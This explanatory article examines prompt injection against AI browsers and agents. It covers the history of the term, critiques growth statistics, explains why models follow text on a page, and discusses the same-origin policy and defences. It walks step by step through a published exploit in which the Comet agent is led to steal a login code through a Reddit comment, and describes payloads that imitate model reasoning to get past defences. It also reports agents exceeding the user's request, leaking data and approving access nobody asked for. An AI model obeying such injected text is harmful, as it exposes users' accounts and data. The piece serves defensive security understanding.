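# Why prompt injection is regarded as one of the fastest-growing security concerns for AI-powered browsing

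## What is prompt injection, and what is an AI browser?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker writes text that the model later reads and treats as an instruction. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in language model that can summarise pages or answer questions about them. In an AI browser, the attacker's text is usually in a web page. The harm depends on what the software can do. If it only summarises, the user may get a slanted or false summary. A browser agent can also open pages, click, type and submit forms for the user, so an attacker who steers it may get it to send a message, change a setting or pass on private data, which security researchers call exfiltration.

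Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the 2026 release announcement for the company's browser agent, gives an everyday example. A user asks the agent to draft replies to their email. One message in the inbox contains an instruction, possibly invisible to the user, to forward the other messages to the attacker. If the attack works, the agent forwards them. The attacker only has to send an email, without stealing a password or breaking into the computer, because the agent works inside accounts where the user has already logged in.

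### What the model reads

A language model continues a text. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number). The model then generates more tokens based on what is statistically likely to follow, which is how a chatbot writes its answers. The model can draw only on what it retained from training and on the text it is given, which engineers call the context.

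In a browser product, the context comes from several sources. The developer supplies standing instructions about the product, its rules and the tools available. The user adds a request. The software then adds whatever it fetches, such as web pages, search results, emails and documents. This fetched material is mostly untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the developer wrote or checked. Nearly all untrusted content is harmless. It appears on reputable sites too, because strangers write the product reviews on a large shop's pages and the messages in a trusted webmail service.

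Simon Willison (2025) stresses in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts he began in 2022, that all of this reaches the model as a single sequence of numbers. In short, this is why text on a page can work as a command.

### How a browser agent works

The model in a browser agent cannot click anything. It can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday at a particular restaurant. The work then runs in a loop:

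1. The software puts the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into the context.
2. The model produces a tool call, for example to open the restaurant's website.
3. The browser opens the site, and the software adds the content of the page to the context as a tool result.
4. The model continues the text, which is now longer, and produces the next tool call, perhaps a click on the booking form.
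5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user.

Researchers had described this cycle of actions and observations before any of the current products existed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early version called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting as it receives observations from its surroundings.

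The loop exposes the agent to outsiders in a way that a plain chat does not. A single request can take the agent through many pages that the user may not choose or look at. Text from an early page can remain in the context when the model chooses a much later action, so an instruction on the restaurant's site could affect what the agent later does in the user's calendar. How closely the user follows the agent's actions varies by product and setting. Claude in Chrome used to ask for approval of every action. In the 2026 release, it can proceed on its own, and a classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) compares each action with the user's request before it runs.

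### How a page reaches the model

A person sees a finished page. The model gets some representation of it, and products differ in which they use.

The simplest way for an AI browser to give a web page to its model is to extract the words and drop the layout. The extracted text can include words a person cannot see or read, such as white letters on a white background or tiny letters. In 2023, Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that could read the page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a page affected the sidebar's model even when the user could not see them.

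An agent that has to press buttons generally needs more than a page's text. It can read the document object model, the tree of headings, links, buttons and form fields that a browser builds from the page's code. The tree lets the agent find the right button, but it also contains labels and descriptions that never appear on the screen.

Other systems take a screenshot and have the model interpret it, sometimes alongside the page structure. A screenshot leaves out text that exists only in the code, but the attack is still possible because these models can read words in images. Willison collected demonstrations in October 2023, soon after OpenAI added image input to GPT-4. In one, Riley Goodside, who had also found some of the earliest prompt injections, uploaded a seemingly blank white square that contained off-white text. When asked what the picture said, the model followed the text's instructions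 to say it did not know and mention a sale at a cosmetics shop.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application himself. An early public case came in September 2022, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used the language model GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes how people soon posted messages that made the bot reveal its standing instructions, and one that made it promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The startup was embarrassed, but the bot had no access to anyone's email or money.

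Indirect prompt injection goes through content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The person at the keyboard is now the victim, and the attacker may never touch the application at all. Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways of delivering the payload, the attacker's text that is meant to be obeyed:

- The attacker can publish it and wait, perhaps using the ordinary tricks of search engine optimisation to push the page up the results.
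- He can send it, for instance by email to somebody whose assistant reads the inbox.
- He can get the user to copy text from a website and paste it into a chatbot.

They also described ways to make any of these harder to notice. A short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one, and the payload can be encoded or placed in an image. With AI browsers, "prompt injection" almost always means the indirect kind.

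Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the two terms are often confused. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get past the model's rules, typically by setting up a fictional scenario in which the rules do not apply. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. He does not count an attack as prompt injection unless the application joins the two.

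A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon, whereas a prompt injection may ask only for something the model is allowed to do. For example, forwarding an email is a normal task for an email assistant, and it becomes harmful only because the wrong person asked for it. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

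Not everyone follows Willison's usage. Greshake and colleagues apply the term "prompt injection" to a malicious user getting around content restrictions. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that two standard references class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. These are the list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A count of "prompt injection" incidents may therefore include many jailbreaks, unless whoever compiled it separated them.

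### Where the term came from

Several people noticed the weakness in 2022. The security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI on 3 May, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, but kept the report private until that September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked publicly whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack"; Willison later credited this user with coining the term four months before he did. Neither the report nor the question attracted much notice at the time.

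The name "prompt injection" caught on in September, after Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained a competing instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead. Warning GPT-3 in the original request that the text might contain tricks did not help. Willison wrote about the examples the next day, 12 September, and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so the visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database runs it. Applications built on GPT-3 worked in much the same way, because their developers wrote the first part of a prompt and attached the user's text to the end.

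Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In his first post, Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. By April 2023 he had added a note saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

In 2022, prompt injection against GPT-3 mostly affected developers whose translation tool or Twitter bot misbehaved. Greshake and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in February 2023, shifted attention to ordinary users. They demonstrated indirect attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. They also described how an attacker might use such access to steal data, commit fraud, spread links to malware, alter summaries or disable the service. They compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running code from an unknown source.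 They expected the danger to grow as models gained autonomy, though autonomous agents were still largely experimental at the time.

### From sidebars to agents

Commercial products took about two years to get there. The Edge sidebar that Greshake and colleagues tested could read a page and answer questions about it. In July 2025 Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, launched Comet, a complete browser with a built-in agent, and in October it opened Comet to everyone. In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that adds an agent to the user's existing browser. By September 2025, desktop Chrome users in the United States with their language set to English could ask Google's Gemini chatbot about the pages they had open. At that stage, Gemini in Chrome could only read pages and answer questions.

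OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, for Apple's macOS only. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) reported that its sidebar could summarise a page, compare products or analyse data on any site. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* also offered Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a preview of an agent mode that carried out tasks on websites. It is better to sort these products by function than by name, because the risk from a page containing injected instructions depended heavily on whether a customer used Atlas as a reading aid or as an agent. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement that Willison reproduced and annotated.

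OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. It had announced in March that it would merge the browser, the ChatGPT desktop application and its coding tool Codex into one program. The agent is still available in other products. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the new desktop application, which supports multiple tabs, downloads and account logins, and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome. Security findings about Atlas from 2025 therefore concern a discontinued product, but its successors do the same kind of work.

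Anthropic moved the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release in 2026 and offers it on every paid plan. It can read, type, click, move between pages and fill in forms, using the user's existing logins. Anthropic presents this access as the main attraction because Claude has no other way to connect to many internal dashboards, older business systems and supplier portals. The extension does not yet run on phones or on other browsers built on Chrome's underlying code.

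### Attack success rate

An agent's resistance to prompt injection is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of tested scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If testers run 200 attacks and 10 work, the rate is 5%. The rate is easy to misread, partly because it may not count every attack. Some attacks never reach the model because the agent does the task without opening the page that contains the payload. Anthropic's current browser evaluation reports the success rate only among attacks that did reach the model. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, encountered fewer attacks than newer models did but still had the highest attack success rate.

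It also matters whether the testers measured the model alone or the whole product, including its safeguards. Safeguards are protections a company adds around a model, such as detectors that scan incoming pages and checks on actions before they run. They are separate from the resistance the model has from its training.

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack works one time in a hundred, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Treating the tries as independent is a simplification that can understate the risk, because an adaptive attacker looks at what failed and revises the next attempt, whereas a static test runs a fixed set of attacks written in advance.

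## Who calls it the fastest-growing threat, and what do they count?

The claim goes back to HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws in their products. On 1 October 2025, HackerOne (2025) called prompt injection "the fastest-growing threat in AI security" and announced that valid reports of it had risen 540% in a year. Valid reports of all AI flaws had risen 210%, and the number of programmes covering AI had risen 270%.

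### What HackerOne counted

The numbers come from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. A researcher's report of a flaw counts as valid once it has passed a check. A valid report means somebody could attack the product, but not that a criminal has done so or that any user has lost anything.

HackerOne published a 540% rise for prompt injection without the number of reports behind it, so the increase could have been from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. Prompt injection is not among the ten most common flaws in HackerOne's five-year chart, which suggests that the starting number was fairly small. The most reported flaw was still cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in the browsers of people visiting someone else's website. Researchers filed 13,197 valid reports of it, which was 14% fewer than the year before and about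 16% of all valid reports on the platform.

The 540% rise also covers AI products in general, and HackerOne gives no separate figure for browsers. It attributed the rise to researchers targeting the way models interpret "user input", which sounds closer to direct injection than to the indirect kind that threatens AI browsers. The total may also include jailbreaks, because HackerOne sorted the reports by OWASP's categories and OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

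### Allowing for the growth in programmes

Researchers had far more AI products to test in 2025 than in 2024, so they would have found more flaws even if the products were just as secure. HackerOne's percentages allow a rough correction for this increase in products.

| Measure | Rise in a year | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.4 |
| Valid AI reports of all kinds | 210% | 3.1 |
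| Total rewards for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.4 |
| Programmes covering AI | 270% | 3.7 |

Dividing 6.4 by 3.7 gives about 1.7, so the average programme seems to have received about 1.7 times as many prompt injection reports as before, a much smaller increase than the headline figure. For AI flaws of all kinds, the same division gives about 0.84, so reports per programme seem to have fallen by 16%.

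The correction works only if the two figures cover comparable programmes, and they may not. In its press release, HackerOne described 1,121 programmes as having AI in scope, meaning the customer had opened its AI products to testing. In the full report, that count also includes programmes that had only received a valid AI report. A rise in AI reports could therefore have increased the number of programmes too.

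Even if the 1.7-fold rise were real, it would not show that AI products had become easier to attack, because researchers were also looking harder. The share of surveyed researchers who worked on AI went from 9% to 19% in a year, and 82% said they were developing skills in prompt injection. The average reward for reporting an AI flaw also rose about 1.4-fold, because total rewards grew faster than the number of reports.

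HackerOne's own data suggest that pay affects how many flaws researchers report. The company examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its rewards by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% from the 12 weeks before each cut to the 12 weeks after. More researchers and better pay could plausibly explain all of the 1.7-fold rise.

### How reports became attacks

Several accounts soon described the rise in reported flaws as a rise in attacks. On the day of the announcement, Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, wrote that prompt injection attacks had risen by 540%. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, wrote that attacks on AI products were surging and gave the same figure as evidence. HackerOne itself referred to a 540% rise in prompt injection "attacks" in a heading of its webinar summary, *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore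 from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*.

HackerOne used the number again on 18 March 2026, when it launched a service that tests customers' AI systems for prompt injection. The data were almost nine months old by then. In the announcement's headline, HackerOne (2026) applied the 540% to "AI vulnerabilities" as a whole, although its own figure for those was 210%, but it used the number correctly in the text below.

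In *From Guardrails to Proof*, a blog post about the new service, Singh and Bozdemir called prompt injection "the fastest-growing attack vector in production AI systems". They added that 40% of organisations had already experienced prompt injection, jailbreaks or bypassed safeguards. That figure is closer to a measure of attacks, but it combines several problems and has no earlier figure for comparison. They describe three surveys, of 99 HackerOne customers, 1,825 researchers and 303 security leaders, but don't say which produced the 40%.

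HackerOne sells the remedy for the problem it measures, which is a good reason to want the missing counts, though it does not make the 540% figure wrong.

### The 2026 edition

The next edition, renamed the *Security Research Report*, covers July 2025 to June 2026. In its public summary, HackerOne (2026) said valid AI reports had grown 222% over two years. The largest increase it highlighted was 557%, for system prompt leakage, in which a product reveals the developer's standing instructions. Misinformation came next, at 455%. The summary contains no figure for prompt injection.

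Prompt injection may account for part of the leakage figure. The people who tricked the recruitment company's Twitter bot in 2022 used prompt injection to obtain its standing instructions, and a researcher could report a similar case today as either prompt injection or leakage. HackerOne's 2025 chart had no separate category for leakage, so HackerOne may now count as leakage some flaws that it used to count as prompt injection.

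The two editions are hard to combine into one trend. If valid AI reports are set at 100 for 2024, they reach 310 in 2025 according to the older edition and 322 in 2026 according to the newer one, which would mean growth of only about 4% in the second year. The counts of programmes with AI in scope are also hard to reconcile. In an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague said the number of these programmes had doubled over two years, but the older edition reported 3.7-fold growth in one year. If both were right, the number would have fallen by almost half in the second year, which is unlikely while companies are adding AI to their products. This suggests that HackerOne changed its definitions, so the 4% figure may be unreliable too.

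Sprague also mentioned a different "fastest-growing" category, business logic flaws, which let somebody abuse a process that otherwise works as designed, such as a shop's refund procedure. In the 2026 survey, 72% of researchers chose this category in a question that covered all of their work, not only AI.

### OWASP's first place

OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks for language-model applications in its 2025 list. It did so again in the edition of 4 August 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). These rankings do not measure how fast a risk is growing.

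For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with a record of incidents. According to Cyber Security News, the vote received about 75% of the weight and the incidents received the other 25%. The record contained 7,714 AI-related incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reported that the project's leaders wanted a risk to be able to move up or down a tier where the vote and the incidents differed widely, but did not want the list to be rewritten on the basis of imperfect data.

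Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Coker quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to stop these attacks. Few clean cases therefore reach a public database, so the count understates the risk.

This is plausible, since attacks that companies block usually leave no public record. But the count would also be low if few criminals were trying, and we can't tell from the incident data which explanation is right. People may also record a prompt injection as something else, such as a data leak if the injected instruction made an assistant leak a file. Ranking prompt injection first is therefore mostly a judgement by people who work on the problem. They may well know about attempts that never become public, but they may also be reacting to the attention the subject receives.

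Prompt injection was already first in 2025, so it could not rise. Among the risks that did rise, Coker highlights excessive agency, which went from sixth place to third. This is harm caused by giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, called excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

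For a browser agent the two risks are closely connected, because its permissions determine how much harm an injected instruction can do.

People also often credit OWASP with the claim that prompt injection affects 73% of deployments. The 2026 ranking cannot support such a figure because it draws on a vote and a collection of incidents. Calculating a share of deployments requires examining a sample of them, including those without the flaw.

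### Warnings about AI browsers

HackerOne and OWASP covered AI products in general. In December 2025, a few weeks after Atlas launched, several organisations issued warnings that apply more directly to browsers.

Gartner, a research firm that advises large organisations on technology, told its clients to block AI browsers. It called them "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", according to APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*. The passage quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner* uses "AI browsers" as another name for agentic browsers, so the advice was mainly about products that can act for the user.

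Gartner's general complaint was that the default settings put user experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the situations that worried it:

- indirect prompt injection
- wrong actions caused by the agent's faulty reasoning
- stolen login details, if someone tricks the browser into visiting a phishing site
- costly mistakes in company purchases
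- employees who have the browser complete their security training for them

Only the injection and phishing cases need an attacker. The others could happen even if no web page were malicious, so Gartner's advice is not evidence that prompt injection in particular is common or increasing. The advice could still be sensible. A company loses little by blocking a new, optional browser, so even a small chance of a serious leak might justify blocking it.

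The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, also warned about prompt injection that month. It based its warning on how language models process text, not on a count of attacks.

OpenAI, which was selling the AI browser Atlas at the time, was almost as pessimistic about a complete fix. On 22 December it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, in which criminals manipulate people instead of breaking into computers, and acknowledged that Atlas's agent mode gave attackers more to target. The statement deserves some weight because OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the danger. But OpenAI predicted that the problem would last, not that it would grow,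 and expected to keep reducing the practical risk by finding and fixing attacks quickly.

Outside researchers whom Nolan interviewed were less hopeful. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security pointed out that a traditional browser treats the web as untrusted by default, whereas an agentic browser lets a page's content influence its actions. He doubted that the benefits yet justified the risk for ordinary users. George Chalhoub of University College London stressed that an agent under an attacker's control could steal the user's emails, personal data or passwords.

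### Reports, attacks and exposure

None of these warnings depends on a measured rise in attacks. Only someone who can see the attempts can measure such a rise, for example a security company that scans the text entering its customers' AI systems.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts that the company observed. Check Point considers long payloads more typical of attacks that arrive through content or target agents, so this figure is more relevant to browsers than HackerOne's. It is still weak evidence of a lasting trend, because it covers only a few months of traffic seen by one vendor. Detections can also increase because the detector has improved, and a detected payload has not necessarily worked. Google instead counts malicious pages on the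 public web, and its count rose by 32%.

Concern has also grown, at least among companies that pay for security testing. Of the 99 customers in HackerOne's 2025 survey, 78% were more worried about AI risks in general than they had been a year earlier.

Exposure, meaning how much an attacker could reach through a successful attack, can grow even if the number of attacks stays the same. It has clearly grown for AI browsers, since Comet, Atlas and Claude's browser extension all launched in the second half of 2025.

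Snow writes in *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe* that the attacks researchers had demonstrated by January 2026 were fairly limited. They obtained email addresses and verification codes or changed browser settings. But Google had already announced a system that lets AI agents make purchases for their users, and an attacker who takes over such an agent could spend the user's money.

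## Why does an AI agent obey text it finds on a web page?

The model cannot reliably identify whose instructions it is reading, so a stranger's text can steer it. The browser also gives the agent access that no website is allowed, so an attacker who steers the agent can do real damage.

### Instructions and data share one stream

Agent software labels the text it passes to the model with role tags, which mark whether each piece came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. A web page arrives as tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order of authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use tool output as information without taking orders from it. If training instilled this order perfectly, the model would treat an instruction on a web page as just another fact about the page.

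But the tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the order. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's web page. They also compared public collections of developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. This overlap is expected, since people write both in ordinary language.

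The model can't simply skip the untrusted text either, because a model that ignored the page could not summarise it.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. The website first sends the database the programmer's command, with a blank where the surname will go, and the database works out the command's structure. The website then sends the surname, which the database can treat only as a value to look for. If a visitor types a fragment of a command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

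The method depends on SQL's strict grammar, which lets the database separate a command from the values in it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that natural language has no such grammar. They place prompt injection in a long line of flaws in which control signals and content share a channel. Old telephone networks, for example, sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel. Developers also made progress against SQL injection and cross-site scripting by changing the structure rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

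The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) based its December 2025 warning on this difference. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He uses the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score a CV against the employer's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A developer might try to imitate a parameterised query by writing the scoring instructions first and leaving a blank for the CV. But the model predicts the next token from the instructions and the CV together, so the CV can still affect how it interprets the instructions.

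David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

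### Why delimiters, warnings and filters only lower the odds

Developers can put markers around the page's text to show where the untrusted content begins and ends, but an attacker may be able to include a forged end marker so that the rest of the payload appears to come from outside the page. Even if developers strip out forged markers, the model may still misidentify the source of the text.

Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They took passages of ordinary web text, put each one inside different role tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because each passage was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI.

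The style of the text affected the classifier's results more than its label did. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In that last case, the probability that the reasoning came from the user was only 2%.

This matters for web pages because the attacker controls the style. Ye and colleagues found that, of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where their measure of confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That is only a correlation, but they also changed the style directly in a separate test. Injected text that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, and the rate fell to 10% after the researchers reworded the text to remove the imitation while keeping the argument.

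Developers can also warn the model not to follow instructions in web pages, or repeat the user's request after the page. The warning is only text that makes some responses more likely than others. It may work nearly every time, but a model can respond differently to the same input, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defenses, one that uses delimiters and one that repeats the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive attack that revised the payload through automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful payload presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little against this payload, because the agent still appears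 to be working on that request.

Phrase filters are even weaker, because an attacker can paraphrase, translate or encode the well-known phrases they block. They may also block harmless pages, such as a news article that quotes an attack. A second language model can recognise a wider range of attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues note that it also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can target it in the same way.

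These measures are still worth using, and David C recommends marking external content because it makes attacks harder. But an early study, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024), found that every model tested separated the two poorly. Better prompts and additional training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence of where the problem started than of how current models behave.

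### The rule that keeps websites apart

A model that follows a stranger's instructions is a nuisance in a chat window but a more serious problem in a browser, because browser security depends on keeping websites away from each other's data.

The main rule is the same-origin policy, which University of Washington researchers describe as an essential part of web security since 1995. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of the same page have different origins. Code on a page from one origin generally cannot read a page from another.

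Suppose a user has a bank's website open in one tab and a malicious page in another. The browser holds cookies, small pieces of data that show the bank that the user has logged in. If code on the malicious page tries to read the user's balance, the browser blocks it because the two pages have different origins. Even if the attacker embeds the bank's page in a frame, a window inside the malicious page, the browser stops the attacker's code from reading it.

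The same-origin policy restricts websites' code, not the user. People often copy information from one site to another, and *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not count this as a violation because the user has chosen to do it.

A browser agent can make the same transfer without the user choosing it. It reads a page on one site, keeps the content in its context, and later types some of it into a page on another site. The browser does not block this, because no website's code has read another website's data. An injected instruction that causes such a transfer works like code that can reach every site the agent can.

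What an agent can read and do depends on the product. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. All seven could read pages as the logged-in user saw them. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's Chrome extension and Comet could also read embedded frames from other origins. Most products either asked permission before reading several tabs or could not read several tabs at all. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge read several tabs without asking, but it could not type into pages.

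However, an agent that can open pages does not need access to existing tabs. It can visit the user's webmail itself, and the browser will supply the cookies.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across origins with Atlas in agent mode. They found that the Gemini, Claude and Comet products had the access needed for such a theft, but the models declined to follow the researchers' simple injections. They concluded that for these products the same-origin policy, which the browser used to enforce in every case, is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

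An agent's access can also let data cross the boundary between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues gave BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, a page containing a frame from another site with private data in it. When asked to summarise the page and enter the summary in a text box, the agent copied the private data into the box every time. In the more ordinary case, where the agent visited two separate sites in turn, they saw leaks only with an injected instruction.

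*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. This would stop some thefts, but *SPIDES* (2026) gives two examples of why the policy fits agents badly. In one, the user's task required the agent to copy a product name from one site to another. A safeguard that asked for approval whenever data crossed origins interrupted all 25 runs of this harmless task. In the other, a malicious direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile were all on the same site, so the policy would have allowed the leak.

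### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the danger of data theft to three conditions. An attacker can steal data through an agent if it has all of them:

- **Access to private data.** A browser agent has this whenever it works in the user's logged-in accounts.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** An agent can hardly browse without reading some.
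- **A way to send data out.** The agent can post a comment, submit a form or send an email. It can also simply open a page on the attacker's server, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data.

Many AI products can read private data, take in an attacker's text and send data out only after someone connects several tools to them. A browser agent can do all three in normal use, on the same page or across several. For example, it may read private data on one site, find the attacker's instruction on a second and send the data to a third.

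Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of attack between 2023 and 2025, and says the vendors fixed most of them by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. For example, a chatbot's developer can stop the chat window from loading images from unknown servers. Blocking that route is much harder in a browser, because opening a page sends a request to the server that hosts it.

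Willison's conditions cover data theft, but an attacker could also get an agent to delete messages or buy something without sending out any private data. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a summary of a page about a billing system. In a note added to the page, an attacker claims that the work cannot continue until someone clears an access review. A link leads to a consent screen on another site, where an agent that follows the note approves access that the user never mentioned.

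### One click, step by step

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated a complete theft through the Comet browser in 2025. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, but they described each step in enough detail to follow. In their demonstration, a user who is signed in to Gmail asks Comet to summarise a Reddit post. An attacker has left a comment on the post with instructions for the agent.

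| What happens | What the model receives | What a person would see on the page | Which protection fails to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks the button to summarise the page | The request and text from the page, including the attacker's comment | A Reddit post with one comment hidden behind a spoiler tag | Reddit's defences against malicious code, because the comment is plain text |
| The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page | The account page, including the user's email address | Ordinary account details | The same-origin policy, because the agent opens the page itself and no code from Reddit reads it |
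| The agent starts a new login with that address | A login page | An ordinary login page | The one-time code that Perplexity emails to confirm the login, because the agent can read the user's email |
| The agent opens Gmail | The email containing the code | The user's inbox with a new message | Gmail's own login, because the user has already signed in |
| The agent replies to the attacker's comment | The Reddit page and its reply box | A new reply containing the email address and the code | The same-origin policy again, because the agent types the data into Reddit as a user would |

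The attacker reads the reply and uses the code to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user clicked only once, and every request the agent made came from the user's own browser and session.

The user had asked only for a summary, which required neither Gmail nor the account page. But Comet's summarise button used an agent that could open other sites, so an injected instruction could make it do more than summarise the page. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity in July 2025, and Perplexity changed Comet in response. The demonstration is therefore evidence of how such an attack works, but not of how Comet behaves today.

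### The same page in a browser that only summarises

Suppose the user opens the same Reddit post in Firefox, using the AI mode that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in early 2026. When the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox writes a prompt with the page's title, its text and a request for a summary. The user can read this prompt in the chat window. Firefox leaves out embedded frames, and in the researchers' tests the model did not receive hidden elements either.

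The attacker's comment might therefore never reach the model. If it does, perhaps because the attacker posted it in plain view, the model, much like Comet's, receives a request for a summary and a competing instruction in one piece of text. It may then follow the attacker's instruction.

The next step fails, however, because the software gives the model no way to open the account page, even though the model can write that it is doing so. The model receives no email address, login form or inbox. The same-origin policy still works because the browser passes on nothing from other sites, and Gmail's login still keeps the attacker out of the user's email. The user sees a strange or misleading summary, perhaps with a link to a malicious site. The attacker gains nothing more unless the user believes the summary or clicks the link.

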